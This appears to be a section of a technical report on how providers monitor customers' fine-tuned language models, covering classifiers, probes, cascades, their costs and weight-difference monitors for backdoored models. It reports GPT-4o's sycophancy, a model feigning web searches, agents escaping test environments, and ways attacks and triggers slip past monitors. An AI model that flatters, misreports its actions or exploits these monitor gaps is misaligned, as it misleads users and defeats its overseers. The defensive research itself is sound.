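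Changes in use also affect ordinary models. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly misbehaviour rates in ChatGPT and found that the median variation during one model's deployment was greater than the median change from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI was also changing its own instructions to the models during this time, so shifts in what people asked can't explain all of the variation. Either way, a rate measured in the first week may not hold in the tenth.

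### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

If large tests are expensive, a provider could try to predict rare behaviour from a small one. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that fails to produce harmful instructions once may still have a small probability of producing them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the elicitation probability and uses it to get more information from each test prompt than a pass or fail.

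Their method converts each elicitation probability $p_i$ into a score,

$$\psi_i = -\log(-\log p_i),$$

and uses a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima. For the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly along a straight line:

$$\log \Pr(\psi_i > \psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. To predict the worst prompt among 90,000, they extend the line to the point where the share is one in 90,000 and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

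They tried this on Claude models with prompts that sought instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 34% were too low. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence rather than of every possible harmful answer, because this was faster.

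Another experiment came closer to a customer's situation. The researchers varied the instructions given to Claude, casting it as an assistant in sales, business, medicine and other fields. They then forecast how likely Claude was to make a misaligned choice on multiple-choice questions under the worst of these instructions. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing one answer per prompt can miss many harmful answers. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to several open-weight models. When they took only the most likely answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once.

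Ten thousand attempts per prompt would be far too many for routine testing, so they found a cheaper way. They shift the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, which produces harmful answers more often, and then correct for the shift:

$$\hat{Q}(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i \mid c)}{q(x_i \mid c)}\,h(x_i; c).$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are answers from the unsafe version, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The fraction compares how likely the real model $p$ and the unsafe version $q$ are to give each answer, so an answer the real model would almost never give counts for very little. With 500 answers, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. A provider could use it on a customer's model because the provider holds the weights.

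Neither method removes the need to find the trigger. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and live prompts come from the same distribution, and their forecast depends on prompts that already bring out the behaviour slightly. A sharp trigger may give no such warning. The investment adviser's answers about car insurance could be fair in all 10,000 attempts, and the line through the ten highest scores would not predict its answers about retirement. Angell and colleagues can precisely measure the probability of a harmful answer to a prompt once somebody has thought of that prompt, but they also found that a harmless rewording can change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

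Both teams studied models as their developers released them, so the results apply to customers' fine-tuned models only by analogy. Jones and colleagues suggest also using their method during deployment, tracking the highest elicitation probability so far as a measure of danger. Live prompts would be representative by definition, but the provider would have to estimate their elicitation probabilities, which usually means running each prompt many times.

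### Users liked the update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failure in the company's own model that tests missed and live use exposed. An update to GPT-4o made the model try too hard to please users. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update had generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had also given the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one in real use. Those users seemed to like the update, and OpenAI released it.

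The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, internal signals and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began returning to the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

This is good evidence that live use can expose within days what a release test missed. But live traffic can miss the problem too. The A/B test showed the sycophantic model to real users, and the results were reassuring because OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the answers, and people like flattery. The investment company's end users might also give its friendly adviser a thumbs-up.

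The case is only an analogy for customers' models, and in some ways the problem was easier to detect than it would be in one of those models. The sycophancy was widespread and had no narrow trigger, and ChatGPT's users send their feedback directly to OpenAI. End users of a customer's product complain to the customer, if they complain at all, and the investment company has no reason to pass the complaints on.

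### Replaying real conversations before release

OpenAI has since found a way to use live traffic in the release test. Williams and colleagues take past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, delete the last answer and have the new model write a replacement. Automated graders then count known kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers, and a separate audit looks for kinds not yet listed. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real traffic to see how well the test predicted the model's behaviour.

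OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, but some were much worse. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 GPT-5.4 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2.

Calculator hacking is one failure that testers wouldn't think to look for. The model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found that an audit of replayed conversations would have revealed it before release. This is only one fairly common behaviour, so it doesn't show how many rarer ones the audit would catch.

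Replayed conversations also look less like tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all traditional tests. This matters if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, because a test it recognises may then fail to trigger the bad behaviour.

Sample size still limits what the method can detect. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Finding an unknown behaviour takes more cases than measuring a known one. For GPT-5.4, the researchers assumed their audit would notice a new kind of misbehaviour once it appeared ten times in about 700,000 answers. Allowing for chance, they could rule out only new behaviours more common than about one in 35,000.

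None of this work involved customers' fine-tuned models. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who allowed OpenAI to use their data, except in a separate experiment with coding agents inside OpenAI. The researchers excluded all traffic from the developer interface that customers use.

If a customer has been using the original model and now wants a tuned version, the provider could adapt the method by replaying last month's requests through the new model, with the customer's permission, before switching over. For the investment company, some of those requests would mention retirement, so nobody would have to guess the trigger, but a grader would still have to recognise the slanted answer.

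The end user's next message may help reveal problems the tests missed. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had AI models search ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user was becoming frustrated or upset, and then work out whether ChatGPT had caused it. Conversations with such a change in mood were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, but the macro deleted entire rows. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the macro and complained.

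The same approach might catch the pharmacy's assistant if a parent wrote back that the doctor had recommended a different dose, but only where the customer's software sends such replies through the model. It would do little to catch the investment adviser, whose end users may leave the conversation satisfied, or the fraudster, whose victims never take part in it.

### From limited traffic to new tests

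Release tests and monitoring work better together if the provider limits a new model's traffic at first. OpenAI does this with its own models through small A/B tests, and after the sycophancy episode it planned an additional "alpha" phase for users who volunteer to give feedback. OpenAI's published procedure has no comparable phase for a customer's fine-tuned model, and the customer decides how quickly to introduce it.

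The pharmacy chain could start with a few branches and 1,000 questions a day, and have a pharmacist check the answers about medicines. If one question in 10,000 gets an answer with the wrong dose, the chain has about a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once within 30 days. That is slow, but far fewer families would receive the wrong answer in the meantime than if every branch had started on the first day.

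Suppose the pharmacist flags one answer. The provider now has a prompt it didn't have before release. It can run the prompt repeatedly to see whether the answer was a fluke, then vary the medicine, the child's age and the wording to find what triggers the error. If the trigger is any question about that painkiller for a child, an error that occurred once in 10,000 live responses may appear in nearly every response in the new test. A few dozen prompts are then enough to check the retrained model, and the provider can add them to the release test for other customers who build medical assistants.

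OpenAI builds some of its own release tests in a similar way. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes one set of prompts based on real conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and another that represents ordinary traffic. The difficult set is useful for checking whether a known problem has returned, but it is a poor guide to how often the problem will occur. Williams and colleagues examined 13 cases in which a misbehaviour rate changed by at least half from one GPT-5 model to the next. The difficult prompts predicted the direction of the change in 7 cases, and replayed ordinary conversations predicted it in 12. A provider that added only flagged prompts to its tests would get better at finding past failures but would still need ordinary traffic to find new ones.

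A limited first phase works best when nobody is trying to get around it. The fraudster can spend the month asking for birthday greetings and request the bank messages once the limit is lifted, so the provider has to keep monitoring the model after that.

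## Classifying each output and what it costs

The most direct way to monitor a released model is to run a classifier on everything it produces. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published error rates and costs for the classifiers that guard their own models. The figures may differ for customers' fine-tuned models, but these are a reasonable starting point for estimating them.

### From text to score to decision

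Suppose the fraudster asks his fine-tuned model to write a text message about a frozen bank account. The provider first has to decide how much of the exchange to give the classifier.

A classifier that reads only the prompt can stop the request before the model generates any output. That could work here, because the prompt asks for a fraudulent message. It wouldn't work for the pharmacy chain, where a parent asks an innocent question and all the harm is in the answer. A classifier that waits for the full output has more information, but the provider then has to delay the answer or let the end user read it before it is classified.

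Anthropic scores the output while the model is still writing. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained a smaller Claude model to estimate, after every token, how likely the complete output is to be harmful. The system stops the output at the first token $n$ where

$$p(y = 1 \mid t_1, \dots, t_n) > \tau.$$

Here $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the tokens so far, $y = 1$ means that the complete output is harmful, and $\tau$ is the threshold. The fraudster's message might score 0.1 after the greeting, 0.5 at the news of the frozen account and 0.95 at the request for a password. A threshold of 0.9 would stop the message at that request.

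Training such a classifier is awkward because each example has one label for the whole text, while the classifier has to give a score at every token. Sharma and colleagues calculated the training score as

$$p = (1 - \omega)\,\sigma(z_n) + \omega \max_{j \le n} \sigma(z_j),$$

where $z_j$ is the classifier's raw score at token $j$ and $\sigma$ converts it into a probability. The weight $\omega$ starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. The second term is closer to real use, since one high score is enough to end the output for good. But only the highest-scoring token contributes to that term, which can make training unstable, so the researchers introduced it gradually.

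A classifier can recognise a harmful output and still stop it too late. Sharma and colleagues ran their system on 10,000 outputs from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. It blocked 96.7% of them, but in 117 cases the text before the stop was already harmful. In an earlier trial, a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an output, and one participant's apparent success depended on that error.

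A classifier that reads the output without the prompt can miss harmful responses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on Anthropic's first system whose outputs looked harmless unless read with the request. The newer classifier therefore reads the prompt and the partial output together. The prompt would matter for the pharmacy too, because a dose can be right for an adult but wrong for a three-year-old, and often only the prompt mentions the patient's age.

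When a score crosses the threshold, the provider can block the output at once or deliver it and flag it for later review. Blocking protects the intended recipient, but every false alarm interrupts someone's work, and the fraudster learns immediately which messages set off the classifier. Flagging interrupts nobody and leaves time for a slower check with more context. OpenAI has used this approach for its own coding agents, with a system that reviewed each session after it ended and sent suspicious ones to people (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). A flag the next morning would be too late for the pharmacy, because the parent would already have measured out the medicine.

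A provider can also combine the two, for instance by blocking outputs that score above 0.95 and flagging those between 0.7 and 0.95.

### What the customer's training can and can't change

Fine-tuning on a customer's examples changes the weights that the original model's refusals depend on. A separate classifier's weights stay the same, so it will give the same fraudulent message the same score whichever model wrote it.

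A comparison by Sharma and colleagues suggests how useful this independence is. They measured how often prompts that people had written to attack a guarded model succeeded under different defences. A version of Claude without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and the safety-trained version to about 14%. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. Safety training made so little difference in this test that losing it might not matter much. But many of the prompts were harmful requests reworded to sound innocent, which a safety-trained model is especially likely to answer, and the researchers didn't test a fine-tuned model.

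The classifier can become less accurate even if its weights do not change. Customers train models to write in unusual formats and specialist language, and the further their outputs are from the classifier's training examples, the less reliable its published error rates become. Customers can also train a model to produce harmful output that ordinary classifiers do not recognise.

A classifier is also limited to detecting the kinds of harm it was trained to detect. Anthropic's researchers start with a "constitution", a written list of forbidden and permitted content. A language model then generates thousands of examples for each item, which become the classifier's training data. The 2025 version for chemical weapons forbids content such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals, and permits high-school chemistry.

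The permitted list for that classifier also includes phishing scams, fake identity documents and Ponzi schemes. Sharma and colleagues put them on the list so that the classifier would learn to flag only chemical weapons. It blocks about 95% of attempts to get chemical-weapons information, but this training also teaches it to let the fraudster's bank messages through.

Writing a new constitution for bank fraud would be fairly easy, and this flexibility is one of the method's main attractions. But to catch the pharmacy's error, the classifier would also need the correct dose, perhaps from a reference table that the pharmacy supplies.

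### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that a fine-tuned model produces a million outputs, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier has 80% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. It flags 80 of the harmful outputs, along with about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its *precision*, the share of flagged outputs that are in fact harmful, is

$$\frac{80}{80 + 1{,}000} \approx 7\%.$$

More generally, if a share $\pi$ of outputs is harmful and the classifier has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, then

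$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1 - \pi)}.$$

When $\pi$ is tiny, precision depends mostly on the false positive rate. In this example, even perfect recall would raise precision only to about 9%.

| False positive rate | Correct alerts per million outputs | False alerts per million outputs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.38% | 80 | 3,800 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
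| 0.05% | 80 | 500 | 14% |
| 0.008% | 80 | 80 | 50% |

The rates of 0.38% and 0.05% come from Anthropic. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues ran their chemical-weapons classifiers on 5,000 ordinary Claude.ai conversations, and the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points. That is only about 19 conversations, so the true rate could easily be 50% higher. The researchers had designed an earlier prototype to be as hard to beat as possible, but it refused about 44% of traffic, too much for any business to use. No participant got past that prototype on all ten test questions.

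Cunningham and colleagues ran the newer system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025 to January 2026 as a "shadow deployment", in which the classifier scores traffic but blocks nothing. It would have refused 0.05% of requests. That share includes any real attacks, so the false positive rate may be slightly lower.

Anthropic's reported false-alarm rate fell by nearly nine-tenths in a year, but most of the drop seems to come from better training, a different list of harms or different thresholds rather than from the new design. When Cunningham and colleagues built a system of the older design for comparison, it refused 0.073% of live traffic, well below the 2025 figure.

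Precision also differs between customers, because some models produce far more harmful outputs than others. If half of the fraudster's 10,000 outputs are harmful, the classifier in the first example flags 4,000 of them and about five harmless ones. An alert is almost certainly correct if it comes from his model, but almost certainly false if it comes from a typical customer's. An unusually high share of flagged outputs is therefore a good reason to look at an account first.

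### Customers whose ordinary work looks harmful

A hospital's model may have to state a drug's fatal dose. A criminal defence firm's model summarises exactly how a client laundered money, and a security company's model explains how an attacker could break into a server. All of this text closely resembles what the classifier should catch.

Sharma and colleagues tested Anthropic's classifiers on 1,000 harmless conversations about chemistry. Claude itself refused 3.6% of the requests, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The same classifiers had added 0.38 percentage points to refusals in ordinary traffic, so false alarms were about nine times as common in the chemistry conversations.

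Security is harder still to classify. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to recognise prompts that ask for help with a cyberattack. One uses an activation probe, a very small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The other uses full language models, which read the prompt and give a verdict.

| Error | Google DeepMind's selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
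|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| False alarms on harmless security prompts | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| False alarms on harmless security conversations | 11.5% | 19.7% | 13.1% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Missed attacks that build up over a conversation | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Missed attacks that an AI model had disguised | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |

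If a security company sent a million harmless prompts like those in the second row, the probe would raise about 67,000 false alarms. If the traffic also included 100 real attacks, only about one alert in 735 would be correct. The probe would probably raise fewer false alarms on a real company's traffic, because experts picked the test prompts for their resemblance to attacks. The percentages in the third row are all multiples of 1/61, so that test set probably contained only 61 conversations, which makes its results less certain.

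The probe's high error rate on security prompts partly reflects a choice. Kramár and colleagues set the threshold to minimise a weighted average of the errors,

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau} \frac{\sum_i w_i\, e_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $e_i(\tau)$ is the error rate on one validation set and $w_i$ is its weight. A false alarm on an ordinary prompt has a weight of 50, a missed attack 5 and a false alarm on a harmless security prompt 2. These weights make sense for Gemini as a whole, since few of its users work in security. For a security company they are badly wrong, because false alarms of the kind that count least are the ones it will meet all day.

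Probes can also miss attacks in long documents, which could affect law firms that paste in whole contracts or case files. A simple probe that was trained on short prompts and averages its score over the whole text missed 99% of the attacks that the researchers had placed in very long prompts. The selected probe, which uses the highest-scoring short stretch of text instead, missed 3%.

A provider could use the training file to set a different threshold for each specialist customer. The file contains the customer's own examples of normal answers, so the provider could run the classifier on them before release. If it flags 7% of the hospital's examples, the standard threshold won't work. The provider could then raise the threshold or add the hospital's usual topics to the permitted content in the constitution. Sharma and colleagues substantially expanded their permitted list to reduce false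 alarms.

Each such exception also lowers recall for a customer whose model has learned to discuss dangerous subjects well. A fraudster who registers as a security company would get the more lenient threshold too, unless the provider checks who its customers are.

Google DeepMind's figures are also of limited use here because its probes classify only prompts, and the researchers leave outputs to future work. A prompt classifier can catch a customer who asks for something harmful, but it would miss the poisoned coding assistant because the programmers using it ask ordinary questions.

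### What the classifier adds to the bill

Sharma and colleagues estimate that their 2025 classifiers add 23.7% to the cost of running Claude. They took 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, counted the tokens each model would process, and applied Anthropic's list prices. The average exchange had about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens.

By those averages, about 97% of the text the two classifiers read was input. The output classifier therefore accounts for very little of the bill, perhaps 0.7% of the cost of running the model. When prompts are long and answers are short, checking only the outputs is cheap, because most of the expense comes from reading the prompts. The balance would be different for a customer whose model turns short requests into long reports.

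Customers' models are often small, so monitoring adds a larger percentage to the cost of running them. Anthropic's classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku and guarded the larger, more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using the same classifiers to guard a fine-tuned model of Haiku's size would cost the same in dollars but make up a much larger share of the total. Kramár and colleagues point out that using a comparably capable model to monitor every exchange could double the cost.

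Cunningham and colleagues built a classifier that reads the prompt and output together, but it cost 50% more to run than the older pair of classifiers. They then looked for ways to reduce the cost, and activation probes saved the most.

While a model generates a token, it computes thousands of numbers in each of its layers. A probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up:

$$p_{\text{probe}} = \sigma(W^{\top}\psi_n + b),$$

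where $\psi_n$ is the list of numbers at token $n$, and $W$ and $b$ are what the probe learned in training. The model has already done the expensive part. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. To stop a single odd word from setting off the alarm, they average the scores of neighbouring tokens. Unlike a separate classifier, a probe depends on the model's internal activity, which a customer's training can change.

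The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues built. The last column counts serious weaknesses, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| System | Cost relative to the older design | Share of live traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (older design) | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
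| One classifier for prompt and output together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

The 3.5% figure is a share of the computing used by the older system, not of the computing used to run Claude. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, reports Anthropic's estimate of the second share as roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. This is fairly close to the 0.8% implied by the older numbers (3.5% of 23.7%).

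The compute saving is large and well supported. The evidence that the system that uses the least compute is also the hardest to get past is weaker. The researchers found one weakness in it in 198,000 attempts, but at the rate found for the two-classifier cascade in the third row, that many attempts would have produced only between one and two.

### Screening everything and reviewing a little

The last two systems in the table are *cascades*. A screen that uses little compute checks every output, and a reviewer that uses more compute checks only what the screen escalates. Because the screen blocks nothing by itself, the provider can set its threshold low and tolerate many false alarms. In Anthropic's production system, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system refused less than 1% of that escalated traffic. For escalated exchanges, the system combines the raw scores of the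 probe and the classifier, giving 55% of the weight to the probe. The two tend to make different mistakes, so the combination did better than either alone in tests on recorded jailbreaks.

A provider can estimate the cost of its own cascade with simple arithmetic. Suppose that the screen costs 1% as much as generating the output, and the reviewer costs 50%. The screen checks everything and escalates 2%. The provider also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the outputs that the screen passed. The total is

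$$0.01 + 0.50 \times (0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98) \approx 0.045,$$

or about 4.5% of the cost of generation. Sending everything to the reviewer would cost 50%.

More than half of that 4.5% pays for the random check, so a provider might be tempted to drop it. But as *Exstill* points out, the strong classifier in a cascade sees only what the cheap screen flags. If the screen and the reviewer have recall $r_1$ and $r_2$, and the provider re-checks a random share $c$ of the rest, the recall of the whole cascade is

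$$r_2\,\bigl(r_1 + c\,(1 - r_1)\bigr).$$

With $r_1 = r_2 = 0.9$ and $c = 0.05$, recall is about 81%, and the random check contributes less than half a percentage point of that. The random check is mainly useful for harms that the screen doesn't recognise at all. If $r_1 = 0$, the cascade catches nothing without the random check and 4.5% of harmful outputs with it, which is enough to discover that the problem exists.

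Kramár and colleagues use a different rule for escalation. They rely on the probe when its score is clearly high or clearly low, and send a case to a language model only when the score falls in between. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, sending it about 8% of cases produced fewer errors than using either the probe or Flash alone. They put the cost at roughly a fiftieth of using Flash for everything. Most of the differences in accuracy are within the margin of error, though, so the evidence is stronger for the lower cost than for the improved accuracy.

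*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) applies the same principle inside a single probe. The probe starts with a simple calculation and adds more complex terms only if the result is uncertain. On an open-weight Gemma model, it came close to the accuracy of the full calculation with only slightly more compute than the simplest version.

### How sampling delays the first alert

A provider that wants to save more can classify only a sample of outputs. Let $s$ be the share that it monitors and $r$ the classifier's recall. Each harmful output then raises an alert with probability $rs$, so the first alert comes at the $k$th harmful output with probability

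$$(1 - rs)^{k-1}\,rs,$$

and on average at number

$$\frac{1}{rs}.$$

If the classifier has 80% recall and the provider monitors every output, the first alert comes after an average of 1.25 harmful outputs. If the provider monitors only 5% of outputs, the average rises to 25, and it takes 74 harmful outputs to have a 95% chance of at least one alert.

How long detection takes depends on the customer. A fraudster who generates 600 messages an hour reaches the 25th harmful output in two and a half minutes. The pharmacy chain's model answers 1,000 questions a day and gives one wrong dose in 10,000 answers, so it produces one harmful output every ten days. If the classifier can recognise wrong doses, classifying every output would first catch one after about 12 days on average. With a 5% sample, it would take about 250 days, and 24 other families would have received a wrong dose by then.

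Sampling therefore suits harms that are frequent or individually small. For rare and serious harms, a cheap screen on every output is usually better than a good classifier on a few. The provider can also change the share of outputs it checks over time, for example by checking all of a new model's outputs in its first month and fewer after that.

The formula assumes that the classifier has the same independent chance of catching each harmful output. But a fine-tuned model may produce nearly the same harmful output many times. A classifier that misses it once will probably keep missing it, so the wait could be much longer than the formula predicts.

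### The bill for monitoring agents

OpenAI's monitoring of its own models takes more computing. In August 2026, it added an estimated 20% to the inference computing for the work it covered, with large differences between kinds of work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI was monitoring tool-using AI agents, some of which had broken out of their test environments that summer, for attempts to steal data or get around safeguards. Its figure is therefore only a loose comparison for a customer's chat assistant.

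OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a cascade that starts with activation probes, followed by an AI reviewer and two stages of automated investigation before any human response. NDTV Profit explains that the investigating agent can reconstruct a whole sequence of events and run code to examine the evidence. Some of OpenAI's internal traffic skips the probes and goes straight to the AI reviewer. Both features probably help explain why the monitoring costs so much more than Anthropic's 1%, although the 20% estimate predates this description by more than two months.

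OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag, because it is still testing whether the probes catch unknown kinds of misbehaviour, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. A provider of fine-tuned models has the same reason to sample, since each customer's training could introduce a kind of harm that nobody anticipated when training the probes.

### Paying people to read the alerts

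Human review may cost more than the computing. In the first example, there were 1,080 alerts per million outputs. If a person needs five minutes for each alert, reviewing them takes 90 hours. At $40 an hour, that costs $3,600, or $45 for each of the 80 harmful outputs found. If the average output costs one cent to generate, the million outputs cost $10,000, and the cascade adds 4.5%, or $450.

For a customer as large as Indeed, with 20 million messages a month, the same rates would produce 21,600 alerts. At five minutes each, reading them would take 1,800 hours, which is full-time work for about a dozen people. Difficult cases take longer. OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to establish that a critical alert is a false alarm, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't.

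At these prices, reducing the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.05% saves about 42 hours of reading per million outputs, or nearly $1,700. The provider could spend another 16% of the generation cost on computing for a better classifier and still save a little money.

Another AI model can screen the alerts before a person reads them. If it dismisses 90% of the false alerts and wrongly dismisses 5% of the correct ones, 76 correct and about 100 false alerts remain. Reading time drops from 90 hours to about 15, and nearly half of the alerts people read are correct.

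OpenAI has avoided most of the cost of human review for outside users. It has adapted its agent monitoring for some external uses of its most capable models, but this version doesn't routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's reviewers, according to NDTV Profit. Where the product supports it, the system pauses the conversation and asks the user to look at what happened. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams.

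Some alerts also need an expert. Almost anyone can recognise a message that asks for a bank password, but it takes a pharmacist to notice that a dose is too high for a child's weight. If the reviewer costs $120 an hour instead of $40, reading the 1,080 alerts costs $10,800, more than generating the million outputs cost.

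## Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original

A provider holds the weights of both the original model and the fine-tuned one, so it can look for whatever the customer's training changed and then check whether the change is harmful, without having to rely on a classifier's fixed list of harms. Outsiders who can only send requests can at most compare the two models' answers, but the provider can also compare their weights and their internal activity on the same prompt.

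Customers pay for fine-tuning to change the model, so a monitor that flagged every difference from the original would also flag changes they wanted, such as adopting their house style.

### Reading the change in the weights

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, which multiply the model's internal activity as it passes from layer to layer. Let $W_{\text{orig}}$ be one of these matrices in the original model and $W_{\text{ft}}$ the same matrix after the customer's training. For the same incoming activity $a$, their outputs differ by $\Delta W a$, where

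$$\Delta W = W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{orig}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

The sum on the right is a singular value decomposition, which splits the change into separate directions $u_i$ and ranks them by their strength $\sigma_i$. If training taught the model one main thing, much of the change should lie along the first few directions.

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) built a monitor on this idea. They take the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices in every layer. While the model handles a request, the monitor measures how closely the activity at each token lines up with each direction, using cosine similarity. It records the highest and lowest similarity that ordinary requests have produced for each direction. If a new request produces a value outside any of these ranges, the monitor flags the request and widens the range to include that value.

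The method needs no training file or examples of harm, and it takes little computation. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions to check. If its activity consists of 4,096 numbers, checking every direction takes about five million multiplications per token. A model with seven billion parameters does more than a thousand times as much work to produce the token.

The monitor raises many false alarms at first, because early requests keep setting new records. After $n-1$ ordinary requests, the next one has a $2/n$ chance of setting a new high or low on a given direction. With $t$ directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about

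$$\frac{2t}{n}.$$

For 1,280 directions, the bound falls below 1% after 256,000 requests. A customer with Indeed's 20 million messages a month would send that many in about nine hours, but the pharmacy chain, with 1,000 questions a day, would need more than eight months. The true rate probably falls faster than the bound, because one odd request can set records on many directions at once.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on 55 models that complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and on three models that other researchers had trained to forget a subject. These are laboratory results, because they simulated users with two public collections of chats.

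| Models | Number | Triggered or "forgotten" cases flagged | False positive rate on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trigger, trained with an adapter | 5 | 66.7% for one model, 100% for the others | 0.20–0.42% |
| Hidden trigger, all weights trained | 45 | 93.3–100% (averages for three kinds of trigger) | 0.56–0.60% |
| Hidden trigger, poisoned reinforcement learning | 5 | 99.8% (average) | 0.70% |
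| Trained to forget Harry Potter | 1 | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Trained to forget hazardous biology and hacking | 1 | 36.2% | 0.74% |
| Trained to block harmful content | 1 | 95.4% | 0.90% |

The last three rows are relevant to targeted misbehaviour because those models change their behaviour on a subject rather than at a fixed phrase. Detection ranged from about a third to nearly all cases. But at a false positive rate of 0.5%, if the trigger occurs in one request in 10,000, a million requests would produce at most 100 correct alerts and about 5,000 false ones.

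The model with 66.7% detection shows a deeper limitation. Zhong and Raghunathan think its trigger words were already common in the ordinary chats, so the monitor had learned to treat them as normal. They got a much better result with different trigger words. The investment adviser's end users mention retirement from the first day, so by the time the false alarms have died down, the monitor's normal range will include the slanted answers. The fraudster's case is worse, because a monitor that learns from his traffic will treat fraud as normal.

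A provider could learn the ranges from public chats instead of the customer's own traffic. The fraudster's messages might then stand out, but so would those of every honest customer who trained a model for an unusual job. A more modest improvement would be to widen a range only after someone has reviewed the request that fell outside it.

The directions can also help show what a customer's training did. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three publicly available chat models and had GPT-5.1 describe what the highest- and lowest-scoring conversations for each direction had in common. Qwen 2.5 7B had 26 directions that involved emoji, while the other models had one or two. In a separate test, Qwen did use emoji more often, in half its answers to suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

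A provider could do the same with a customer's live traffic and get a readable but perhaps incomplete list of changes. Political content made up roughly 2% to 4% of the OLMo training examples that the researchers sampled, yet none of the descriptions for OLMo mentioned politics. The researchers suggest that the data may not have changed the model's behaviour much. Another possibility is that a mild slant is too weak to appear among the 20 strongest directions.

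### One probe for many customers' models

A customer's fine-tuning can change the internal activity that activation probes read. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) addressed this by training a single probe on many fine-tuned versions of a model, so that it might learn signs of harm that remain after fine-tuning.

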